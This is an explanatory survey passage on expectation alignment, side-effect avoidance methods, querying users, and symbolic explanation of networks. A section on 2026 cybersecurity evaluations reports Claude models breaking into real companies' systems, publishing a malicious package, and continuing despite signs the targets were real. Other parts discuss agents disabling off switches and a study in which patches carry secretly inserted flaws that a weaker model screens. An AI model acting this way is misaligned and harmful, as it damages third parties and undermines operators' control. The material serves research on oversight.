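- A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for it in D^R fails to meet an expectation there.

Suppose the commander offers a reward of 20 for reaching the room, minus the cost of the route, and the robot takes route B. If the commander's only expectation is that the robot reaches the room, the reward is not misspecified, even though the route surprises the commander. If the commander also expects the robot to use corridor A, perhaps to look for survivors there, the same reward is misspecified. The definitions therefore distinguish what the commander predicts from what the commander cares about.

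People could in principle give the robot the expectation set itself. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that people usually don't because the list may be far longer than a reward, and because they leave out states they think the robot could never reach.

### The two switches

Sometimes no reward is both acceptable to the user and right for the robot. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove this with a robot that can press one of two switches. One switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the robot can do nothing more in either. The user wants the robot to end up in the safe state and believes that switch 1 leads there, but it is switch 2 that does.

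Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for pressing the switches.

- If r₁ > r₂, the robot presses switch 1. In D^H this leads to safety, so the reward is human-sufficient. In D^R it leads to the unsafe state.
- If r₁ < r₂, the robot presses switch 2. In D^R this leads to safety, but in D^H it leads to the unsafe state, so the user would reject the reward.
- If r₁ = r₂, both switches are optimal. Even if the user assumes that the robot will choose switch 1, an optimal policy in D^R leads to the unsafe state.

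So every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there is no single true reward for both domains, and that this rules out methods that look for one, such as inverse reward design.

That conclusion is too broad. The proof works because the reward can depend only on which switch the robot presses. A reward of 1 for arriving in the safe state would make switch 1 optimal in D^H and switch 2 optimal in D^R, and would satisfy the user in both. The paper's definition of a reward excludes such a reward, because it attaches rewards to actions and the robot takes no action in the final states. However, the paper's experiments attach rewards to states.

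Rewards on states can fail too, but showing this takes a larger example. Suppose the commander wants the robot to pass the first-aid post and then stay in the room. The reward is *c* for each step at the post and *r* for each step in the room. On the commander's map, the only way to the room is past the post, where the robot could also wait forever. To keep it from waiting, *r* must be greater than *c*. In the real building, the robot cannot wait at the post, but a gap in a wall lets it go straight to the room. Passing the post then replaces one step in the room with one step at the post, so *c* must be greater than *r*, which contradicts the first condition.

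A reward given only once for passing the post would work both on the map and in the building, but it would have to depend on where the robot has been. The problem in both examples is that the reward cannot refer to what the person cares about. If it could, it might simply reward the robot for meeting the person's expectations. For tasks that consist of reaching some states and avoiding others, the two accounts would then differ mainly in notation.

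Inverse reward design fails with the switches if its features describe only which switch the robot presses. If they also describe the final state, the robot can recognise that it lacks information. In the designer's world, pressing switch 1 and reaching safety always go together, so the robot can't tell from the proxy which one the designer values. It is in the same position as with the two conflicting sensors in Lavaland, and could ask. The theorem does not apply to the cooperative game, because it requires two different domains and the game has only one.

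### Asking which states matter

In expectation alignment, the robot must find a policy that meets the person's expectations in D^R, or recognise that none exists. Mechergui and Sreedharan give an algorithm for the case where each expectation is to visit or avoid a state. The robot knows D^H, and the person expects it to choose an optimal policy.

The algorithm uses linear programming, which finds the best values for a set of variables under linear constraints. The variable x(s,a) stands for how often the robot takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits counting for less. An optimal policy comes from maximising

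Σ x(s,a) · r(s,a)

subject, for every state *s*, to

Σ_a x(s,a) = δ(s,s₀) + γ · Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′,a′) · T(s′,a′,s)

The constraint keeps the visits consistent. The robot can be in a state only if it started there, in which case δ is 1, or if it arrived from another state. The algorithm then goes through five steps:

1. It solves this program in D^H to find the highest value that the person thinks the robot can achieve.
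2. For each state, it looks for a policy with that value that visits the state. If there is none, the person may want the robot to avoid the state.
3. For each state, it looks for a policy with that value that never visits the state. If there is none, the person may want the robot to go there.
4. It switches to D^R and looks for a policy that visits every state from step 3 and avoids every state from step 2.
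5. If no such policy exists, it asks the person about a state that causes a conflict, updates the lists and tries again.

Step 4 is also a linear program. It gives each candidate state a variable *d* ≥ 0 and minimises the sum of these variables, with x(s) − d = 0 for states to avoid and x(s) + d > 0 for states to visit. If every *d* can be 0, the policy satisfies all the candidates. (The paper prints the last condition as "≥ 0", but every policy meets that, so the inequality has to be strict.)

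In the rescue building, the commander expects the robot to go through corridor A. The algorithm therefore lists corridor A and the room as places the commander may want the robot to visit, and corridors B and C as places it may have to avoid. If the robot cannot clear the rubble, it can take B only after the commander says that it need not use A and may use B. From these answers, the robot learns that the commander expected it to use A but did not require it to.

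If the robot can clear the rubble, it does so without asking anything and takes A at a cost of 10, because this satisfies every candidate expectation and step 4 ignores cost. The algorithm guarantees that the robot meets the person's expectations, but the plan may be wasteful.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested it on five types of grid world, from 3×3 to 12×12 cells. The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to about 14, with the highest average on an 11×11 grid. The slowest problems took less than four minutes on average.

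They compared it with two other methods. Minimax-regret querying, which asks the user about possible side effects, solved none of the problems within half an hour. A version of inverse reward design was much faster but violated about one to six expectations per problem. This version gave a positive reward to every state on the "visit" list and a negative one to every state on the "avoid" list, omitting the original's main step of inferring a distribution over true rewards. It also couldn't ask questions. The comparison shows that asking is better than treating every candidate as a real wish, but it provides little evidence about the method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed.

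### Goals too obvious to mention

The algorithm needs to know exactly what the person believes, which is rarely possible. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou et al., 2025) replaces the known D^H with a set of possible ones. It focuses on cases where the person leaves something out because they think it will happen anyway.

Their example is a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist does not know about the metro and expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre. If the tourist wants to see these places, saying so seems unnecessary, because every route they can imagine passes them. A system that knows about the metro may send the tourist underground, where they would see neither.

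Tulli and colleagues call a state a bottleneck if every path to the goal passes through it. Their method collects the bottlenecks from all the models the person might have and treats them as candidate subgoals. It then works out which combinations of them the robot can achieve, and chooses questions to minimize the expected number asked. The robot first asks about the subgoals it cannot achieve, since it has to ask about them in any case. If the person wants one of these, the robot cannot satisfy the request. Otherwise it can rule that subgoal out and may already have a suitable plan.

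In simulations on 4×4 grids with 20 possible models of the person, the robot needed 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 when it asked about every candidate. On 8×8 grids, it needed about 3 questions instead of 12 in three of the four environments but saved no questions in the fourth. These figures come from three trials per configuration, and some of the differences on 6×6 grids were not statistically significant. Tulli and colleagues have not yet tested the method with people.

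Bottlenecks also include only what a person considers unavoidable. They would reveal that the tourist may want to cross the river, but not that the commander wants the robot to stay out of water the commander thinks isn't there.

### Language models that ask

The definition of a misspecified reward is fairly easy to adapt to a learned policy. D^R describes the effects of actions in the world rather than the robot's internals, so applying the definition doesn't require reading a network's weights. A learned policy may not be optimal, but an engineer can run it many times and count how often it visits the states that people care about. The algorithms are harder to transfer because they require D^R and the person's beliefs in explicit form.

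A language model could perhaps do the same reasoning without an algorithm. Suppose a user asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the user's current account, overdrawing it. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) uses this example to motivate a test of whether language models can work out such unstated goals, and whether asking questions helps.

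They generated 500 problems in five standard planning domains. In each problem, the user had two to six goals, and the robot knew only some of them. The user also had two to four false beliefs about the starting state and proposed a plan that worked only if those beliefs were true. The language models received the robot's model, the user's plan, and the user's model without its goals, all in PDDL. The language models had to list all of the user's goals.

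In the first experiment, none of the models asked a question before answering. This is weak evidence that they don't ask when they should, because the prompt requested a final answer in a fixed format. In the second experiment, the prompt told them to ask questions. Another language model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, answered in the user's place, and the models then tried to list the goals.

The table gives the share of hidden goals that two of the models found, with the final request worded the same way in both experiments.

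| Domain | Gemma, without asking | Gemma, after asking | Qwen, without asking | Qwen, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 33% | 66% | 44% | 47% |
| Childsnack | 49% | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Driverlog | 37% | 52% | 66% | 57% |
| Rovers | 48% | 60% | 75% | 70% |
| Satellite | 30% | 37% | 55% | 51% |

Asking questions helped Gemma in every domain and doubled its score in Blocksworld. Qwen improved slightly in Blocksworld and got worse in the other four domains, although it asked about four questions per problem and Gemma only two. Qwen was well ahead on average before asking, but afterwards both models found about 54% of the hidden goals.

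The share of answers containing at least one goal that the user did not have also rose after questions, from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. This partly explains why Qwen's share of completely correct answers in the Rovers domain fell from 52% to 37%. In Blocksworld, Gemma's share of completely correct answers rose from 13% to 42%.

The simulated user makes these results hard to interpret. It often listed all the goals, so the model had nothing left to infer. At other times it gave false information, for example that the robot's incomplete list of goals was complete. It received the user's goals but not the user's mistaken model, so it could not answer as someone with those beliefs would.

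Sikes and Sreedharan used only open-weight models with 24 to 70 billion parameters, which are less capable than the leading commercial systems. Mistral completed enough problems for comparison only in Blocksworld, where its share of hidden goals rose from 33% to 46%. Llama completed very few. The results are therefore a poor guide to what the strongest models can do. But even a model that can predict what people generally want would still need information about what a particular user believes.

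### Tests that were connected to the internet

In 2026, a false belief about a test environment contributed to real break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information, called a flag, by breaking into another machine. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look. But a configuration error had left the machines online, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, knew this.

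Three models were involved:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four runs it obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
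- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Applying expectation alignment to these incidents is this reference's own analysis; neither Anthropic nor Mechergui and Sreedharan do so. The operators expected the flag to be found, ⟨{flag found}, >, 0⟩, and no real outside system to be breached, ⟨{real outside system breached}, =, 0⟩. They stated only the first expectation. In D^H, the world as they understood it, no action could reach a real outside system, so an instruction to find the flag was human-sufficient. In D^R, some actions could reach one. The operators left out the second expectation because they thought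 it could not be violated, one of the reasons Mechergui and Sreedharan give for incomplete instructions.

Whether the instruction was also misspecified depends on whether the model could reach the flag by legitimate means. If it could, going through a real company's systems would only cause delay, so doing so would not be optimal and the fault would lie with the model's policy. If it could not, every policy that failed to find the flag scored equally badly, so the harmful policies were among the optimal ones and the instruction was misspecified. The second case seems more likely, at least for some runs. Anthropic reports that models turned to the internet after having trouble reaching their intended target, and that it had never tested an exercise with mixed signs of realism and no intended solution within the exercise's scope.

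An instruction to find the flag without touching any system outside a given list would have been acceptable to the operators and correct in the real world, so the theorem about the two switches is no obstacle here. Anthropic says the models would probably not have gone online if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. The query algorithm would also have put a breach of a real system on its list of states to avoid, because no optimal policy in D^H leads to one. It would then have looked for another way to find the flag and, if there was none, asked the operators. The models did not have all of D^H, but the prompt included the most important part, that there was no internet. A model that found a connection could have reported that this contradicted the prompt.

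The formalism does not explain why the models continued as evidence accumulated that the systems were real. It compares the person's beliefs with D^R, which it assumes is correct. In these incidents, the models' own reasoning contained a third description of the world, and the definitions do not cover an agent that misreads its surroundings.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told there was no internet. In September it revised this view, and it now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and partly to recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a task.

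Anthropic's experiments help separate these explanations. If a false belief were the whole cause, correcting it should change the behaviour. Researchers reran the models from points within the incidents and edited what the models saw. When the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. It had already recognised that the company was real but had assumed the exercise included it, so its mistake was largely about what the operators allowed.

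Mythos 5, by contrast, was more likely to mention possible harm when there were clearer signs that the environment was real, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to identify them as coming from real systems. The evidence was therefore good enough for the model to recognise, so the false statement in the prompt cannot fully explain its behaviour.

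The internal research model falls somewhere in between. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped the attack, but in most reruns it continued.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests. Mythos 5 again took unauthorised actions on the live internet, but this time the testers had connected it deliberately. They knew it was online, though they may have been wrong about what it would do.

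## Avoiding harm that nobody mentioned

A person can leave something important out of an instruction even when their beliefs about the world are correct. Someone who sends a robot across a room may know that a vase is in the way but not think to mention it. If the robot breaks the vase, that is a side effect, meaning a change that someone minds but that the stated objective neither required nor ruled out. Planning and alignment researchers both study side effects under that name, and they often start from the same paper.

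### The vase in the way

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands on the quickest path, the agent will probably knock it over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the agent might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every possible harm. An objective that covers only one aspect of the environment gives the others no value, so the agent will accept major damage to them for a tiny gain.

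Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. They also expected side effects to be similar across tasks, since knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is cleaning or painting. A general remedy therefore seemed possible, and one they suggested was an impact regulariser, which penalises the agent for changing the environment.

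In a footnote they connected the problem with the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had described in 1969. The frame problem is that a description of an action has to cover what the action leaves alone as well as what it changes. Classical planners handle this by assuming that any fact an action neither adds nor deletes stays as it was. Goals carry no such assumption, so a fact the goal does not list may end up true or false. A classical planner would therefore break the vase too.

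### Comparing with doing nothing

A penalty for change needs something to compare the world with. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into a baseline state s′ and a measure d of how far the current state s has moved from it. The agent then maximises

r − β · d(s ; s′)

where r is the reward for the task and β is the weight of the penalty.

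An agent that uses the starting state as its baseline may interfere with changes that would have happened without it. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Agents that tried to preserve the options they had at the start took the dish off the belt, because nobody can restore the sushi once the customer has eaten it.

Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this but creates another problem. In a second test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

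Krakovna and colleagues therefore used the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for the rescue only once and gains nothing by undoing it. To detect delayed harm, it has to simulate what would follow from each option. Even this baseline fails if doing nothing is itself disastrous. A self-driving car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it is not penalized for spilling coffee on the seats.

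The simplest measure d is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. But one irreversible action already brings this to its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability looks at all the states the agent could reach:

d(s ; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_x max( R(s′ ; x) − R(s ; x), 0 )

S is the set of states, and R(s ; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the undiscounted version, R(s ; x) is the probability of ever reaching x, so only irreversible changes count. The discounted version also depends on the number of steps.

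In small grid worlds, relative reachability with the stepwise baseline avoided all these problems. But it doesn't distinguish irreversible changes people want from those they don't. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, and it will do so only if the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking them. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable for anything more complex than a grid world.

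### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, considered goals instead of states. Designers can correct a bad reward after seeing what it leads to, but this is no use if the agent has already destroyed something that the correct reward depends on. Under attainable utility preservation, the agent therefore tries to keep its ability to pursue other rewards unchanged. For each of these auxiliary rewards, Q_i(s,a) is the most it could still collect after taking action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing:

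R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s,∅)

The auxiliary rewards don't have to be good guesses at what people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that five were enough. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so an agent that protects a few arbitrary goals protects many others too.

The weight λ has an upper limit. Finishing the task ends the episode, so the agent can no longer collect any auxiliary reward and the fraction equals 1. A reward of 1 for finishing then becomes 1 − λ. This is 0.33 when λ = 0.67, but it is negative when λ is above 1, so the agent never finishes.

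Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses, to discourage it from disabling its off switch. An agent about to be shut down can achieve more by disabling the switch, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests with the inaction baseline, most agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while those also penalised for gains did not. Penalising gains may also lead the agent to avoid improvements that people would welcome.

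A one-step comparison can still miss the harm. Suppose the agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and staying on is worth 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although disabling the switch makes a difference of 250 compared with being shut down. The simplest version of the method failed a test of this kind. Turner and colleagues address this by simulating several steps of inaction after each option, which requires a model of the environment.

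### What the state of a room reveals

Both penalties discourage large changes whether or not people want them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes how to infer what people want from the state of the room. If people have used a room for a while and the vase is still whole, they have probably been walking around it. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan, a co-author of the 2019 paper, links that work to her worry about the house of cards, whose existence suggests that somebody cares about it.

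Suppose a person who did not care about the vase would have a one in ten chance of breaking it each day. The vase would then survive 30 days with probability 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04, whereas a careful person's vase would certainly survive. If a robot initially considered both kinds of person equally likely, finding the vase intact after 30 days would make it 96% sure that the person is careful.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm applies the same reasoning to every sequence of actions that could have produced the present state s₀. It looks for the reward weights θ that make this state most probable:

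θ\* = argmax ln p(s₀ | θ)

In grid worlds, the robot avoided a vase in its path and harvested apples without being told to, because somebody had already put apples in a basket. It also put a battery into a toy train to keep the train running, which relative reachability penalised as a side effect.

Shah and colleagues' robot broke a vase in a part of the room where the person had never needed to go. Even a careless person would have left that vase intact, so the robot could not infer from it whether the person cared about breaking vases. A robot using relative reachability avoided the vase. Shah and colleagues' robot also avoided it when it was unsure where the person had started, because some of the person's possible paths then led past the vase.

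The algorithm requires a model of how actions change the world, as well as hand-written features. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner et al., 2021) replaced these with learned models, and its agent reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single state. The experiment tested whether the agent could copy what people do, which is easier to see in a state than what they avoid.

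### Asking for permission

Planning researchers had worked on side effects long before *Concrete Problems*. Mechergui and Sreedharan trace one approach to a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, in which the planner must not change certain features of the world. The difficulty with this approach is knowing which features to protect.

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, lets the robot ask the user which features of the world it may change, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. (This is Shun Zhang, not the Yu Zhang who worked on explicable plans.) The robot may change free features, must not change locked ones, and treats unknown ones as locked until the user says otherwise. To find the best policy under these rules, it can use the same linear program as expectation alignment, with x(s,a) = 0 for every state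 in which a locked or unknown feature has changed.

The robot chooses its questions in two stages:

1. It finds the best policy with no unknown features locked, notes which ones that policy changes, and repeats the calculation with different combinations of them locked. Any feature that none of these policies would change is irrelevant, so the robot never asks about it.
2. If it may ask about only *k* features, it considers the worst case for each possible query. The regret is how much better it could have done by asking about other features, and it chooses the query whose maximum regret is smallest.

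In a 6×6 grid with ten carpets, this method took less time than an exhaustive search and found equally good queries. But the number of policies to compute can double with each relevant feature, so the method ran out of time in Mechergui and Sreedharan's comparison.

The method also assumes that the robot starts with a safe policy and asks questions only to find a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by the same researchers, drops this assumption. Its robot tries to ask as few questions as possible before either finding a safe policy or proving that none exists.

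Toryn Klassen, Sheila McIlraith, Christian Muise and Jarvis Xu took a different approach at AAAI in 2022. They compiled the avoidance of side effects into a classical planning problem that an ordinary planner can solve. The standard technique for preferences of this kind is to add two actions for each fact worth preserving, which can be used at the end of the plan. One carries no penalty but requires the fact to be as it was at the start, while the other carries a penalty and has no such requirement. The goal requires one of the two for each fact, so the optimal plan balances the damage against the effort of avoiding it.

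### A robot, a vase and a door

Suppose a robot has to reach a switch in a house where the vase is whole and the door is closed. It has four options:

- go straight past the vase and knock it over, at a cost of 4
- go through the door and leave it open, at a cost of 6
- go through the door and shut it again, at a cost of 7
- go around the outside and change nothing, at a cost of 12

The first choice for d is undiscounted relative reachability, measured once at the end against a world in which the robot did nothing. The vase and the door have four combinations of states, all reachable at first. Breaking the vase makes two of them permanently unreachable, so d is 0.5, while opening the door leaves all four reachable, so d is 0. With β = 10, the total is 4 + 10 × 0.5 = 9 for the route that breaks the vase and 6 for the route through the door, so the robot goes through the door and leaves it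 open.

Suppose the robot uses regret-based queries and may ask about one feature. If it asks about the vase, the worst case is that the owner would have allowed only the door. The robot then goes around the outside at a cost of 12 when it could have taken a route that costs 6, so its regret is 6. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the owner would have allowed only the vase. The robot then incurs a cost of 12 instead of 4, so its regret is 8. The robot therefore asks whether it may break the vase.

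| What the owner minds | Relative reachability | One question, about the vase | Two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Door left open, 6 | Vase broken, 4 | Vase broken, 4 |
| A broken vase | Door left open, 6 | Outside, 12 | Door left open, 6 |
| An open door | Door left open, 6, a side effect | Vase broken, 4 | Vase broken, 4 |
| Both | Door left open, 6, a side effect | Outside, 12 | Outside, 12 |

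With one question, the two methods never choose the same route. Relative reachability doesn't penalize the open door because the robot could shut it later, although it never does. Zhang and colleagues point out that an open door can let the cat out. If the simulator included a cat that had left for good by the end, half the combinations would be out of reach. Leaving the door open would then have a total of 11 and shutting it a total of 7, so the robot would shut it.

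The query method never causes a side effect in this example, but its only question is odd, since few owners will agree to a broken vase. The method minimises the worst case without considering how likely each answer is. If the chance of permission is 5% for the vase and 70% for the door, the expected cost is 11.6 when asking about the vase and 7.8 when asking about the door. Zhang and colleagues also experimented with a version that uses such probabilities.

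A planning compilation could give another answer. With penalties of 20 for a broken vase and 2 for an open door at the end, the four totals are 24, 8, 7 and 12, so the robot opens the door and then shuts it. But someone has to choose the penalties, and this version does not account for anything that happens to the cat while the door is open.

### Harm outside the model

All of these calculations assume that the vase, the door and possibly the cat are in the robot's model. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that every model of a complex setting leaves something out, whether people wrote it or a machine learned it. A robot cannot ask about a feature missing from its model, because it has no representation of that feature.

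*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) gives the example of a robot that pushes a box across a rug and makes the rug dirty, without knowing that this could happen or that anyone would mind. The paper proposes having the robot learn from the user's feedback or having somebody change the surroundings to prevent the harm, for instance by rolling up the rug. Learning from feedback usually requires some damage first, and changing the surroundings depends on a person noticing the problem.

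People's beliefs are easy to leave out of a model too. In 2023, Klassen and colleagues extended the problem to epistemic side effects, which are unwanted changes in what people know or believe. A robot that moves a vase to another room without damaging it still leaves the owner with a false belief about where it is. To avoid this, the robot needs a model of what the owner believes, as in human-aware planning.

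### Who cites whom

The two fields cite each other. Zhang and colleagues based their example on *Concrete Problems*, and their 2020 paper cites Turner and colleagues. Turner and colleagues cite the 2018 query paper, as do Krakovna and colleagues in a later version of their paper. Slides from a 2019 talk by Krakovna, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), list the query paper among other approaches. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) also cites it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) cites both query papers and Saisubramanian and colleagues. Shah and colleagues, however, cite early versions of both penalties but not the query method.

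The alignment researchers also gave reasons for choosing a different approach. Krakovna and colleagues called the query method promising but not general, because it relies on features of the state. Turner and colleagues did not want to assume that a designer can specify all the relevant constraints. Zhang and colleagues, in turn, objected that *Concrete Problems* would penalise every side effect, when the robot could ask which ones matter. Both sides knew of the alternative, but they disagree about whether it is reasonable to require a list of features.

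The query paper had unusually close links to alignment research, which may have helped. IJCAI filed *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* under "Planning and Scheduling", but part of its funding came through the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Singh (2017) had also presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop called "Aligned Artificial Intelligence", as *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects in Factored Markov Decision Processes*. The query paper also uses Markov decision processes, as the alignment papers do. Klassen and colleagues' classical version appeared after most of the alignment papers discussed here, so those papers could not have cited it.

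### Agents that work on software

A language model agent that edits code can also cause side effects, such as deleting a file that another program needs. Software suits these methods better than a house in some ways, because an engineer can copy a project, run a command on the copy and compare the result with the original.

| Method | What it needs | What a software project offers |
|---|---|---|
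| Relative reachability | A baseline, a simulator and all the states | A copy can serve as a simulator, but 300 files that are each changed or unchanged already have about 10⁹⁰ combinations |
| Attainable utility preservation | A baseline and a value for each auxiliary goal | Goals such as passing a test are easy to write, but their long-term values are hard to compute |
| Preferences from the state of the world | A model of how people produced the present state | The version history records many past states, though not why people left something alone |
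| Regret-based queries | A list of features, a model of what actions do, and someone to ask | Files and permissions are easy to list, but the effects of an arbitrary command are not |
| Planning compilations | A domain model and a cost for each unwanted change | Few projects have a model that covers everything a command might do |

Doing nothing is usually a clear baseline, since the agent can decline to run a command. But Amodei and colleagues' warning about a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box still applies. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may do more damage than one that finishes.

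A copy is also a poor guide to anything outside the project. An engineer can restore a deleted file but can't recall a sent email or a package that strangers have installed. Locking everything by default helps because it also protects systems that nobody expected the agent to reach, like those in Anthropic's incidents.

Language models can supply some of the knowledge that earlier robots lacked. Krakovna had already asked in her 2019 slides whether measuring side effects is useful, or whether an agent could learn to avoid them with a person in the loop. A model that has learned that people care about vases doesn't need a reachability calculation to discover this. But as Dragan points out, the model's objective may still not include avoiding what people mind.

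Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the penalty from attainable utility preservation to language model agents. They replaced the values Q_i with scores q_i from other models, so nobody has to compute what the agent could still achieve. The agent chooses the action with the highest

U(s,a) − λ · Σ_i |q_i(s,a) − q_i(s,a₀)|

where U is the agent's own score and a₀ is a cautious baseline action. After each decision, a controller raises λ if the action did harm and lowers it slightly if it did not. Over time, this keeps the rate of harm at or below a chosen target, provided that the baseline is harmless.

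The main test used 300 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue, one each in a long, a medium and a short attempt, with the short attempt as the baseline. On average, half of the long attempts came with a secret instruction to insert a security flaw. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch in ten calls, each given only the patch and four random files from the project.

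| Rule for choosing a patch | Patches with an inserted flaw | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the short attempt | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty, with a target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Penalty, with a target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the long attempt | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The harm stays near or below the target, but the controller would achieve this even with uninformative scores, as long as a larger λ pushed the agent back to the short attempt. A better test is to compare the scores with random choice. Choosing the long attempt at random for one issue in eleven, and the short one otherwise, would also give a rate of 5% and solve about 13.5% of the issues. A random rule with a rate of 21% would solve about 18.5%. The scores therefore gained only two to four issues out of 300 over random choice. The method coped well when the share of sabotaged patches suddenly rose from 20% to 80%,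 staying within about 2 percentage points of the target, while an adjustable majority vote went well over.

Overman and Bayati also tried the method on text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels unethical actions. These games have no option to do nothing, so they used the action with the fewest violations as the baseline. In one game, with a target of 15%, the violation rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

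In both tests, the researchers had defined the harm in advance. The flaws were sabotage, which is a different problem from damage an agent does by accident while pursuing its goal. The controller also learned after every patch whether the patch contained a flaw, whereas somebody would have to notice and report an unforeseen side effect before the controller could learn from it.

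## Explaining and checking trained networks with symbols

Planning methods need a domain model, and a trained network has no readable one, so researchers who want to apply these methods to a network have to get the model elsewhere. Some learn parts of it by trying actions in a simulator, and use them to explain an agent's choices. Others write a model of the agent's surroundings and check how the network behaves there. Interpretability researchers at AI companies mostly work without a domain model and study the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

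### Explanations in the user's own terms

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2022. It starts from a user who asks why an agent did not follow some other plan, called the foil. The agent can run the foil in its own simulator and find that it fails or costs too much. But the simulator may be a neural network, or may describe each state as a string of bytes, so its output would mean nothing to the user. The method therefore expresses the answer in concepts that the user supplies.

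A concept is a statement that is true or false in a given state, such as "the door on route C is unlocked". Someone provides example states where it is true and others where it is false, and a classifier learns to tell them apart. Together, the classifiers turn any state into a list of true statements, the form classical planning uses for states. The method then looks only for one missing precondition if the foil fails, or for a few action costs if the foil's total cost is too high, rather than building a whole domain model.

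Suppose a network chooses the rescue robot's route, and the commander asks why the robot did not take the short cut on route C. In the simulator, take-C-short fails. Three of the commander's concepts are false in that state: "A is clear", "C is unlocked" and "the lights are on". Any of them could be the missing precondition, so the algorithm runs a process of elimination:

1. It samples states close to those in the robot's plan or the foil, for example by random walks.
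2. It tries the failed action in each of them.
3. If the action works in a state where a concept is false, that concept cannot be a precondition, and the algorithm crosses it off.

If the shortcut works in a state where the door is unlocked, the lights are off and rubble blocks A, the algorithm crosses off every concept except "C is unlocked". Random walks alone would never find such a state, because no action unlocks the door, so someone would also have to vary the starting state. If the algorithm crosses off every concept, it reports that the user's vocabulary is insufficient.

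When a foil works but costs more than the agent's plan, the explanation gives a minimum cost for an action whenever certain concepts are true. In a video game example, the agent's plan costs 20 and attacking costs at least 500 when there is a skull on the left, which rules out every foil that attacks the skull.

Since the samples are limited and the classifiers make mistakes, the system also calculates how likely each explanation is. Suppose the action has just worked in a state where concept *c* was true. If the classifiers are accurate, the probability that *c* is a precondition becomes

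p / (p + q · (1 − p))

where *p* is the probability before this observation and *q* is how often *c* is true in general. If *c* is true half the time and *p* starts at 0.5, ten such observations raise the probability to 0.999. If *c* is true in 99.95% of states, 500 observations raise it only to 0.56, because the action would have worked in the presence of *c* anyway.

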